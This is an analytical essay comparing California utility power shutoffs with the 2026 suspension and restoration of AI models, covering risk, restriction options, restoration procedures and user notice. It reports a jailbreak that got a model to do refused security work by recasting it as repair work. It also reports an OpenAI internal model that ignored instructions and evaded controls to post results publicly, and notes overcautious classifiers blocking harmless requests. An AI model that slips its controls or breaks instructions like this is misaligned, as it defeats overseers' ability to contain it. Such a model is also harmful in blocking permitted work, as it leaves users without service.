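Besides harming people who rely on medical equipment, a shutoff leads people to run generators. The exhaust contains carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can kill people while they sleep indoors. Carbon monoxide from portable generators kills around 100 people a year in the United States, many of them during power outages. A generator wired wrongly into a house can also send current back into a line that crews believe is dead.

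During a power shutoff, mobile phones lose service as the batteries at the masts run down. In PG&E's shutoff in late October 2019, more than half the mobile phone sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, stopped working. Farther north, officials were ordering well over 100,000 people to leave because of the Kincade Fire. People without a phone signal, television or internet may not receive an evacuation order, and those who do have to drive through junctions with dead traffic lights. Regulators later required phone companies to provide 72 hours of backup power in areas with a high fire threat.

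Few of these dangers have been reliably counted, so it is hard to weigh them against the harm from the fires avoided. In extreme wind, the risk from fire is almost certainly greater than the risk from a shutoff, since one fire like the Camp Fire kills more people than many shutoffs combined are likely to. In moderate wind, it is less clear which risk is greater.

### What Fable 5 did, and what officials feared

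A jailbreak report for an AI model is roughly like a branch found on a utility's power line. Both are evidence that something could have gone wrong, and people disagree about how badly.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, received the Amazon paper from Anthropic. Her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest public account of it. The researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Claude models software with known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but helped when the researchers described the job as ordinary repair work. After several more manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders need a model to do exactly this.

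On the first evening, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, it also described the code that demonstrated an exploit. By then it had repeated the tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

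If those tests are right, what the researchers obtained added almost no risk. But a task that even Haiku can complete is weak evidence of how far Fable 5 would go on a harder one. Anthropic says the model underneath Fable 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if people can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the risk could be large enough to prompt a government to step in.

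There was some reason to worry about jailbreaks. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, cited by CNAS, says that testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a post on X, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Sacks's view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*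 (Albergotti, 2026) quotes the accusation that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Sacks was relaying conversations with other people, but an official also told Axios that the government had spent hours failing to persuade the company to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, contrasts Sacks's claim of a refusal with Anthropic's complaint that it had received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak. The two accounts seem compatible, since a company that heard about a jailbreak and thought it harmless might well refuse to withdraw a product over it, but Krikorian thinks they can't both be true.

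The technical case for the government's view is hard to check. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether the export-control bureau had done the analysis itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department.

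Accounts of CAISI's opinion differ in emphasis. An unnamed official told Axios, in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had judged Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but still let this technique through. CAISI's own findings would help clarify this, but The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that, shortly before the order, officials had told the unit to stop publishing them. CAISI did still publish a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July.

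Officials may have had evidence beyond Amazon's paper. At least five other companies called them before the order, according to Axios, and what the companies told them is not public.

### A second fear

The jailbreak was only part of the government's case. The order cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

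Anthropic's tests on other models don't address this fear. Someone with direct access to Mythos 5 wouldn't need to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and might use Mythos 5's answers to train a copy, for which Haiku would be no substitute. If the suspicion was correct, cutting off Mythos 5 could have removed real risk, although closing the suspect account might have done so too. There is too little public evidence to judge.

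### Where attackers could have gone

An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was less inclined to single out Anthropic. He told the Treasury secretary about the Fable 5 jailbreak but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan.

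Rival models were available, and their safeguards were not an obvious obstacle to misuse. CNAS reports that AISI had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards with a universal jailbreak after six hours of testing. Krikorian cites another AISI test, in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, completed it in three of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts.

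Attackers could also use open-weight models, which anybody can run because their developers publish the files. Once people have copies, no government can switch them all off. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which came out days after the order, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4-Pro was eight months behind, but across a broader range of abilities.

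A gap of several months can matter a great deal. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest leading models. But TechInformed reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. A weaker model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually refuses.

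How much risk moved elsewhere therefore depends on what attackers could have got from Fable 5. If they could have got only the sort of help that Amazon's researchers obtained, almost all the risk would have moved to other models. If a better jailbreak would have given attackers the full abilities of Mythos, they had no equal substitute, and the suspension delayed them by up to 18 days. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic's researchers as warning that one person using a model with those abilities could turn a month of software patches into working attacks in an afternoon.

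Usage figures show some switching between AI models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. But Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before the release, and a new, cheap model would have attracted users anyway. The figures also cover all traffic, nearly all of it presumably legitimate, so they don't show whether attackers switched.

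### Whether defenders lost more

Many security professionals believed that the suspension did more harm to defenders than to attackers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised the open letter against the order, and that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter by 16 June. After the models returned, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. That is plausible, but Moussouris offers no data on attackers.

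In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy recounts that the letter's signatories wrote both that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and that the order had taken the best models from defenders. These claims are in tension, because if attackers could switch to equally good models, defenders could too.

The argument that a suspension takes more from defenders than from attackers is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Trusted defenders had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, while most attackers had no access to it. Fable 5 was never much use for security work. The signatories themselves said its safeguards were so sensitive that they became a joke among security professionals on launch day, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

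Even the loss of Mythos 5 may have set defenders back less than it seems. Krikorian writes that one release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, which shows how useful such a model can be. But by late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and developers had patched only 97 of those flaws. A project with many unrepaired flaws doesn't urgently need to find more. Defenders would lose most where they could repair flaws as fast as the model found them, or were using it to write the repairs.

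### What would show that it prevented anything

CNAS recommends that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry. This would directly measure the risk a model adds beyond what other models already pose, if the tests included tasks hard enough to distinguish Fable 5 from Haiku. The case for suspending Fable 5 would have been much stronger if a variant had led it to build an attack that no rival could match.

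Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could have searched the three days before the order for accounts using the same technique to attack real targets. Finding such accounts would show that the danger was more than hypothetical. Investigators would then need to know whether those users gave up after the order or succeeded with another model, which would probably require several AI companies to compare records.

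Anthropic knew of no harmful result on 12 June, but this is weak evidence that there was nothing to prevent, since the model had been out for only three days and victims often discover attacks much later. A drop in cyberattacks during the suspension, followed by a rise in July, would also show little about whether the suspension prevented attacks, because the number of attacks varies for many reasons and Fable 5 came back with the reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases.

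That repair is the one clear reduction in risk, though a small one if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak. If Sacks is right that the company had refused to make a fix, the order deserves some credit for pressing it to do so. The repair did not require 18 days without the models, because engineers can train a new safety classifier while a model stays in service.

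## How much to switch off and when to restore it

A suspension is proportionate when it is the narrowest and shortest restriction that removes enough of the risk. If engineers can repair a flaw in a safeguard while the model stays in service, the flaw alone does not justify switching the model off for everybody.

Switching off the whole service is rarely necessary. Suppose misuse of a model would add an expected $40 million of harm over ten days. Withdrawing the model would prevent all of it and cost users $10 million, while blocking one type of request would prevent 90% of it and cost users $1 million. Withdrawal easily passes the cost-loss rule, but blocking is better, because going from blocking to withdrawal would cost users another $9 million and prevent only another $4 million of harm.

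If the expected harm were $400 million, blocking would leave $40 million, so withdrawal would be well worth the extra $9 million. An operator should therefore apply the rule to the decision whether to suspend, to each step up in severity, and to each extra day.

### How PG&E made its shutoffs smaller

PG&E's shutoff in October 2019 cut power to more than 700,000 customers. Five of its shutoffs in the second half of 2024 affected between 212 and 21,340 customers each, according to its revised counts. A shutoff in July 2026 affected 5,186 customers.

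This comparison makes the company look better than it should if the later winds were milder. A fairer measure is how many customers would have lost power in the same weather without the new equipment. Cal OES's *Report to California Legislature Regarding Filsinger Energy Partners* (2025), from the governor's emergency office, gives PG&E's figures for November 2024. About 21,000 customers lost power, and PG&E kept it on for almost 193,000 others, or 90% of those who would otherwise have been cut off. That percentage depends on PG&E's estimate of how many customers would have lost power without the equipment.

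Nearly all the customers spared from PG&E's July 2026 shutoff kept their power because of switches on the lines. A rural line may run from a substation through a town and then up into dry hills. If the only switch is at the substation, the utility has to black out the town to cut power to the hills. A second switch where the hills begin lets it keep the town's power on. If the town is on the far side of the hills, the utility can sometimes supply it from another line. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) credits switches on 13 lines with keeping the power on for 21,994 customers, and rerouting with keeping it on for another 790.

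Microgrids can power a group of buildings from a nearby generator while the main line is off. They usually serve places such as fire stations, markets and medical facilities. PG&E's *PSPS Pre-Season Report* for 2025 lists 13 microgrids, only two of which would have generators in place before the fire season. PG&E considered using microgrids in July 2026 but found no opportunity to do so.

Better forecasts helped too. PG&E's weather model used to divide the land into squares three kilometres across. The squares are now 0.7 kilometres across, so the company can shut off power on a windy ridge and keep it on in the neighbouring valley.

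A narrow shutoff is more likely to leave a dangerous line live, as PG&E's did before the Kincade Fire.

### Breakers that act in a tenth of a second

In July 2021, PG&E began using a method that leaves the power on in dry weather until a fault occurs. When a branch touches a line, ordinary protective equipment may wait a moment before cutting the power, or switch it off and back on, in case the branch falls clear. PG&E changed the settings so that the power goes off within about a tenth of a second and stays off until a crew has checked the line. By May 2022, the new settings covered 25,500 miles of line, according to PG&E (2022).

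PG&E reports that its equipment started about 58% fewer fires in high-threat districts in 2025 than in an average year from 2019 to 2021, before the company had fully adopted the breaker settings. It was also burying lines and cutting back trees, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the settings.

The drawback is that a squirrel or falling twig can now cause a blackout. In October 2021, the CPUC counted more than 500 unplanned outages from the new settings in about three months, affecting more than 560,000 customers (some presumably more than once). That is not far below the number affected by the October 2019 shutoff, though these outages were spread over a season and most were probably much shorter. Nobody could warn these customers, because the outages were unpredictable. During the 2021 pilot, PG&E cut the average length of these outages by 40%.

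The commission has required monthly reports on the breakers since November 2021, including how many Medical Baseline customers, schools and hospitals lose power each time. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) states that the company doesn't know which customers need electricity to pump well water unless they have applied for a generator rebate on those grounds.

Counting only planned shutoffs overstates the improvement since 2019, because some of the burden has moved from a few large, announced interruptions to many small ones that come without warning.

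AI companies face a similar choice. A safety classifier works much like a fast breaker, since it leaves the model on and interrupts a user only when a request looks dangerous. Like the breaker, it makes mistakes and gives users no warning.

### Six ways to restrict an AI model

An AI company has more choices than on and off. The table lists six restrictions, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Restriction | What the company does | A weakness |
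|---|---|---|
| Block a type of request | Filters requests or answers on a dangerous subject | Stops honest work on the same subject |
| Limit speed or volume | Caps how many requests a user can make in an hour | A patient attacker may need only a few answers |
| Remove tools | Stops the model from browsing the web or operating other programs | Breaks products that rely on those tools |
| Limit access to vetted users | Keeps the model on only for people or organisations it has checked | Attackers may take over an approved account |
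| Move users to a fallback | Sends every request to an older or weaker model | Products may behave differently |
| Withdraw fully | Refuses every request | Products stop working |

The order depends on the user, because vetted access is the same as full withdrawal for anyone who isn't on the approved list. A company can also combine restrictions, for example by keeping hospitals on the full model and giving everyone else the fallback.

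Much of this list goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early attempt to set out what a company could do about a dangerous model already in service. The paper sorts the options into five groups: restrictions on users, on frequency of access, on capabilities, and on uses, and shutdown. Shutdown includes destroying the model as well as suspending it. All five require the company to still control access, so none of them works for open-weight models.

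O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with invented cases. In one, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the company caps requests per hour for everyone except customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but withdraws it completely because it decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

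The 2023 paper recommends a low threshold for mild restrictions and a high one for shutdown, but leaves the exact thresholds to companies and industry standards. Later proposals focus on matching the response to the danger. Rasser's July 2026 proposal specifies a response for each level of danger, which Hayum's ranked list of responses to jailbreaks does not.

### When the order is about nationality

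Anthropic cut off everyone after the order of 12 June because the order took effect immediately and the company could not tell which users were foreign. The order did not require a worldwide shutdown, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, an account by the digital-policy project CADE.

OpenAI's block in Italy was easier to confine because that order concerned people in one country. A website can estimate someone's location from their internet address, though a VPN can make the estimate wrong. The June order depended on citizenship, which is almost impossible to infer from an internet address. It covered an Indian engineer in Seattle but not an American on holiday in Rome.

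To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed to complete something like a passport check on each user before the order arrived. In its advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells AI companies to consider whether they now need such controls. A service open to hundreds of millions of people would then have to hold an enormous store of identity documents, which would be an attractive target for thieves. The checks still wouldn't cover people who reach the model through a downstream provider. O'Brien and colleagues note that these users are harder to identify, and that identifying them may require the downstream provider to check them and share data.

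Checking nationality makes more sense for Mythos 5, whose few users were all at organisations Anthropic had already selected. But limiting access to American companies would not have been enough to comply, because the order also covered foreign nationals working in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Each company would also have had to block its foreign employees from using the model. If Anthropic had agreed this with its partners in advance, some American security teams might have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

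Nationality is also a poor way to narrow a restriction if the danger is a jailbreak. American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign criminals can, and most foreign users had no interest in it. A restriction by nationality is somewhat better suited to the government's other fear, foreign military intelligence, though a spy agency is the sort of user most likely to have a false identity or a stolen American account.

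Anthropic already had most of what it needed for a narrower response to the jailbreak. It had released Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes how Fable 5 passed such requests to the older Opus 4.8. Within days, the company could probably have added a crude filter that sent Opus 4.8 every request to find or repair security flaws, and later replaced it with a more precise one. That would have annoyed programmers but left most other uses unaffected.

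However, the order restricted who could use Fable 5, whatever they used it for. Anthropic had to block foreign users even from translating a recipe, so a better filter would not have let it comply. If the order had covered only the reported technique, or security work in general, Anthropic could have used its existing controls. But the government would have had to trust those controls, and it had issued the order because somebody had just got past them.

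### Rasser's intermediate remedies

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, argues that the government should have had options between doing nothing and a global shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes four levels:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the company repairs it and watches for misuse.
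- If the model gives moderate help to people misusing it, the company keeps it available under conditions, with narrower access and more detailed logs.
- If the model has a high-risk capability and people can get past its safeguards, the government imposes temporary restrictions and requires a fix.
- For an acute threat to national security, the government issues an emergency order and begins a classified review.

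Rasser would also set time limits. In an acute case, the government would have 72 hours for a first review, after which it could impose a temporary order. Independent experts would then check the finding, and the government would have to publish its decision or record it in writing within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

Rasser argues that reviewers could assess an advanced model in 72 hours, even though its developer has spent months testing it, because they would only be checking one specific claim against results they already had from testing the model before release. That is plausible for a claim like the one in Amazon's report, which described particular prompts and their results. It would be much harder to check a suspicion about who had been using Mythos 5 in that time.

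Judging by their accounts of the jailbreak in June, Anthropic would have placed it on the first of Rasser's levels, and the officials would have placed it on the third or fourth. The levels don't resolve the disagreement, but a review begun on the evening of Friday 12 June would have produced a judgement by Monday evening. If the review had confirmed the results of Anthropic's tests on other models, Fable 5 could have returned two weeks earlier than it did.

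The 30-day limit would have made no difference, because the suspension lasted only 18 days. A government could use all 30 days for a fault that takes an afternoon to check. A better rule might require officials to renew the order every few days and explain what they still need to find out.

For Rasser's levels to work, someone must also have the power to impose the milder ones. If officials could have compelled a repair in June, they might have had less reason to use export controls.

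### How a utility restores power

Utilities restore power in two steps. First, meteorologists give an all-clear when the weather on a stretch of line no longer meets the minimum conditions for a shutoff. Then crews inspect the line for damage, make any repairs, and switch it back on.

In the July 2026 shutoff, the all-clear came at 6:47 a.m. for most lines and 8:38 a.m. for the rest. PG&E reported that it used 84 people and 11 helicopters to inspect about 620 miles of line and found no damage. The first customers had power again by 8:43 a.m. and the last by 4:17 p.m. The average wait after the all-clear was 3.6 hours.

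Other inspections have found hazards, even though those hours of waiting on a calm morning may look wasted. PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021) reports at least four on 3,200 miles of line after a shutoff that August, and crews found 11 in November 2024. The crews had to check every mile because nobody knew where the hazards were. The Lahaina fire probably shows what can happen when lines aren't checked before power is restored.

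PG&E restores each stretch of line as soon as it passes inspection, so customers on a short, undamaged line don't wait for those on a long, damaged one. The CPUC also requires the utility to explain why any line stays off for more than 24 hours after the all-clear, but doesn't require it to restore a line that is still unsafe.

### How Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back

The June suspension also ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its efforts had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". His letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5.

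Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense because risk depends on who is using a model as well as on what it will do, and a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies is easier to trust than the general public. These partners also had the most to lose from the suspension. If the first stage required only identifying them, it could have happened in the first few days.

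The government's requirements are still unclear. According to Wingrove and Metz, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had resolved their security concerns. A company can't check whether it has met a condition like that. Italy's regulator was more helpful in 2023, when it gave OpenAI a list of measures and a deadline.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the answer may be too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users see a notice when this happens, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

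The false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a buffer of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing serious. It made this buffer unusually wide for Fable 5 from the start. In its view, Amazon's technique reached only into the buffer, and the new classifier closed that gap.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 uses the technique, and the classifier catches 99% of these attacks but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, it would stop 99 attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests, or roughly a thousand harmless requests for every attack. Anthropic has published the share of attacks blocked but not the share of harmless requests flagged, so outsiders can't work out the real ratio.

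These mistakes may still be cheap. In the earlier example of a million users, the fallback was worth $1 a day less to each of them than the main model. If the classifier sends 1% of their work to the fallback, they lose about $10,000 a day in total, and it would take a thousand days for the loss to match that of a ten-day suspension. If it sends 20%, it would take only 50 days. A filter that stays on for years can therefore cost more than a suspension, so the company should keep measuring false alarms even after users stop complaining about them.

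*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some users complained that coding was more restricted than before and that basic biology questions were blocked. The biology blocks may have little to do with the June repair, because Fable 5 had refused some biology questions from its release. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and said it would try in the coming weeks to distinguish these tasks better from misuse.

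Restoring a model early with an overcautious filter is often better than keeping the model off until the filter is exact, because users get most of the service back while engineers narrow the filter. The risk is that the company never narrows it.

### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

In 2026, OpenAI voluntarily carried out a smaller suspension, of a model that only its own staff were using. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model also kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models would have stopped.

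OpenAI once told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which called for posting results on GitHub, and got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but it couldn't take back the leaked method, in this case a useful idea, because other people had already seen it and used it in their own entries.

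After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and made the model's actions easier for staff to see. It also built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The monitor can stop the model and prompt the user to decide whether to continue.

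OpenAI tested the monitor by putting the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. This is fairly close to inspecting a power line before restoring power. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

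The evidence has some weaknesses. OpenAI set the test, graded it and gave no figures. A model may not repeat its earlier behaviour when placed in the same situation, so a replay without problems doesn't prove that the safeguards would have worked. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. Still, the company restored access only to a limited group and kept watching, which gave it another chance to catch anything the test had missed.

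A pause like this is far less disruptive than suspending a public service. It affected no customers, and the staff who lost access to the model worked for the company that was repairing it.

### Why the conditions should come first

An operator should set the conditions for restoring a service before suspending it, because afterward the people involved will have reasons to misjudge when to restore it. A company losing revenue every day will be tempted to call a weak repair good enough. An official who allows a model back too early may be blamed for an attack but probably won't be blamed for an extra week of waiting, and so will be tempted to keep adding requirements.

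Preparation also saves time, because testers who have already agreed on how to judge a repair can start on the first day. It lets users decide whether to wait or set up a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues write that a company that has promised customers its service will almost never be down may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model, so the promise should include an exception for emergencies.

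But conditions for restoring a service are hard to set when nobody has thought of the fault. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the behaviour that led to the pause. If the company had promised to restore the model once it passed those tests, the faulty model could have gone straight back into use. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

A utility has a version of the same problem, because it doesn't know which pole will fall. It can still commit in advance to inspecting every mile and repairing what it finds. An AI company can likewise fix the procedure before it knows the fault:

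1. Reproduce the fault, or record that nobody can.
2. Within a few days, publish a test that the repair must pass, leaving out details that would help attackers.
3. Try the repair against variations of the fault as well as the original, and measure how much harmless use it blocks.
4. Have somebody outside the team that made the repair confirm the results.
5. Restore the service to a small group first, then widen access if nothing goes wrong.
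6. If the suspension passes a set date, explain what is still missing or restore the service.

The second step allows for a fault that is still unknown. The test can't be written until somebody understands the problem, but the deadline for writing it can be set before then. If investigators later discover that the fault is worse than they thought, they should be able to make the test harder, provided they say what they have learned. O'Brien and colleagues similarly allow for surprises by recommending general thresholds for severity, temporary restrictions during an investigation, and a way for staff to act when no automatic trigger has gone off.

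This procedure is weaker than a utility's inspection because a crew can see most of the damage that would make a power line start a fire, whereas a model can pass every variation its testers think of and fail on one they don't. The difference is largest when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, since a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

Sometimes nobody will find the cause, or no repair will last. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model known to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and accept that some models should never return. The company should not restore such a model just to meet the deadline in the last step. If it no longer expects to restore the model, it should announce that the model is retired, so that users stop waiting and move their work elsewhere.

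## What warning users are owed

Users can plan around a suspension only if somebody tells them about it. An operator owes them four kinds of notice:

1. in advance, that a suspension may come
2. at the start, that it has begun
3. while it lasts, what has changed, even if nothing has
4. at the end, that the service is back, or that the operator has cancelled the suspension

An urgent danger may leave no time for advance notice, but it is no reason to skip the other three.

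Some advance notice doesn't depend on any particular danger. Months before the fire season, a utility can explain what a shutoff involves, how alerts will arrive and what to have ready. A company can do the same for an AI model on the day of its release.

### California's sequence

CPUC's *Decision Adopting Deenergization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019) set a minimum timetable for notices. The commission added a deadline for cancellations in 2021.

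| When | Who must hear |
|---|---|
| 72 to 48 hours before the shutoff | Public safety partners, such as emergency services, local governments, and water and phone companies |
| 48 to 24 hours before | Everyone else who may lose power |
| 4 to 1 hours before, if possible | Everyone affected |
| When the power goes off | Everyone affected |
| Just before restoration begins | Everyone affected |
| When restoration is complete | Everyone affected |
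| Within 2 hours of a decision to cancel | Everyone the utility had warned |

Public safety partners get the first warning because other people depend on their preparations. A water company has to get generators to its pumps before customers lose water, and a county has to find out who will need help.

The notice periods are targets, because a forecast can change overnight. If a utility gives less than two hours' notice, it must explain why in its report on the shutoff. Commission staff collected the rules in CPUC's *Unofficial Compendium PSPS Guidelines and Rules* (2022). The commission closed the rulemaking in December 2024.

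PG&E now sends more notices than this timetable requires. Its *PSPS Event Notifications* (2026) lists a notice for a shutoff that is delayed but still possible. PG&E says it also updates customers every day until their power is back, and whenever the estimated restoration time changes.

A utility's customer list leaves out many people who lose power, such as visitors and tenants whose landlord holds the account. PG&E lets anyone sign up for alerts about an address. A bill in the California Legislature's 2025–26 session proposed going further by having utilities warn both customers and non-customers through the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television broadcasts.

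### What went wrong in October 2019

PG&E had these guidelines in October 2019 and broke them badly enough to incur a penalty. CPUC lists four failures across that autumn's shutoffs:

- PG&E's website was down or not working for most of one shutoff.
- Its online outage maps were inaccurate.
- Public safety partners could not get into the secure portals where PG&E had put data for them.
- About 50,000 customers, and 1,100 Medical Baseline customers, received no advance notice across three shutoffs.

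The three shutoffs cut off roughly 1.9 million customers in total, counting some more than once, so the customers PG&E did not warn made up fewer than 3%. Even at that low rate, a missed call can be dangerous. Someone whose oxygen concentrator has a four-hour battery may have to call an ambulance at night because they didn't know to pack a bag and leave that afternoon.

The other three failures affected people whom PG&E had warned. People who receive a notice that they may lose power want to know whether their street is included and how long the outage will last. If the website is down, they phone the call centre. If the map is wrong, some of them prepare for an outage that doesn't affect them, while others lose power without having prepared.

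Batjer's corrective orders of 14 October indicate what the regulator thought had caused the trouble. According to CPUC, PG&E had to ensure that its website and call centres kept working when demand was high. It had to send counties and tribal governments maps that matched its latest plans, which suggests that the maps had lagged behind the changing boundaries of the shutoff. It also had to set up a better way of communicating with local emergency managers and train its emergency staff in the Standardized Emergency Management System, the common procedures that Californian agencies use in a disaster.

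PG&E could have foreseen the surge in demand, since its own notices caused it. Any operator that sends millions of people to one web page should expect them to arrive at once. An AI company should therefore test its status page under that load and should not run it on the systems it is about to switch off.

### Whether notices have improved

PG&E presumably leaves far fewer customers unwarned now than in 2019, simply because it cuts off far fewer. Its largest shutoff in the second half of 2024 affected 21,340 customers. If it had failed to warn the same share as in 2019, fewer than 600 would have gone without notice. The share of customers left unwarned is therefore a better measure of whether notices have improved, and a fall in the number is only weak evidence.

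The rest of the record is mixed. In 2021 the commission found that all three large utilities had failed to follow many of its guidelines during the late-2019 shutoffs. In January of that year it ordered Southern California Edison to correct faults in its 2020 shutoffs. Later in 2021 it adopted a third set of guidelines, which require a "results-based approach" to improving notices, according to CPUC's *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines*.

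Edison's compliance was still disputed five years after the rules came in. In August 2024 the Center for Accessible Technology, the disability organisation that had wanted higher enrolment in Medical Baseline, asked the commission to make Edison answer for "substantial failures" to notify customers. The commission denied the request (CPUC).

### False alarms

Even when the forecast is good, many warnings are not followed by a shutoff. Suppose a utility warns people two days ahead whenever the chance of a shutoff reaches 40%, and its estimates are exactly right. On average, six of every ten warnings it sends at 40% will not be followed by a shutoff. If it waited until it was nearly certain, people would have only an hour to prepare. Because a warning is much less disruptive than a shutoff, it is worth sending at a much lower level of risk than would justify a shutoff.

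The utilities' reports to the commission can be used to count false alarms event by event. In one of the largest, PG&E warned roughly 70,000 customers of a shutoff, then called it off on the day the Camp Fire started. The warning counts as a false alarm because the shutoff did not happen, even though the danger was real.

People may start to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Most of the research is about storms, and its findings are mixed.

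Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where more of the warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. By contrast, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes missed the state in the same summer and found that the false alarms had little effect on people's decisions about evacuating.

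The difference may come from how much people can find out for themselves. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days before it arrives, but a tornado warning gives them only minutes to decide whether to trust it. A power shutoff is more like a hurricane, because notice comes a day or two ahead and anyone can check the wind forecast.

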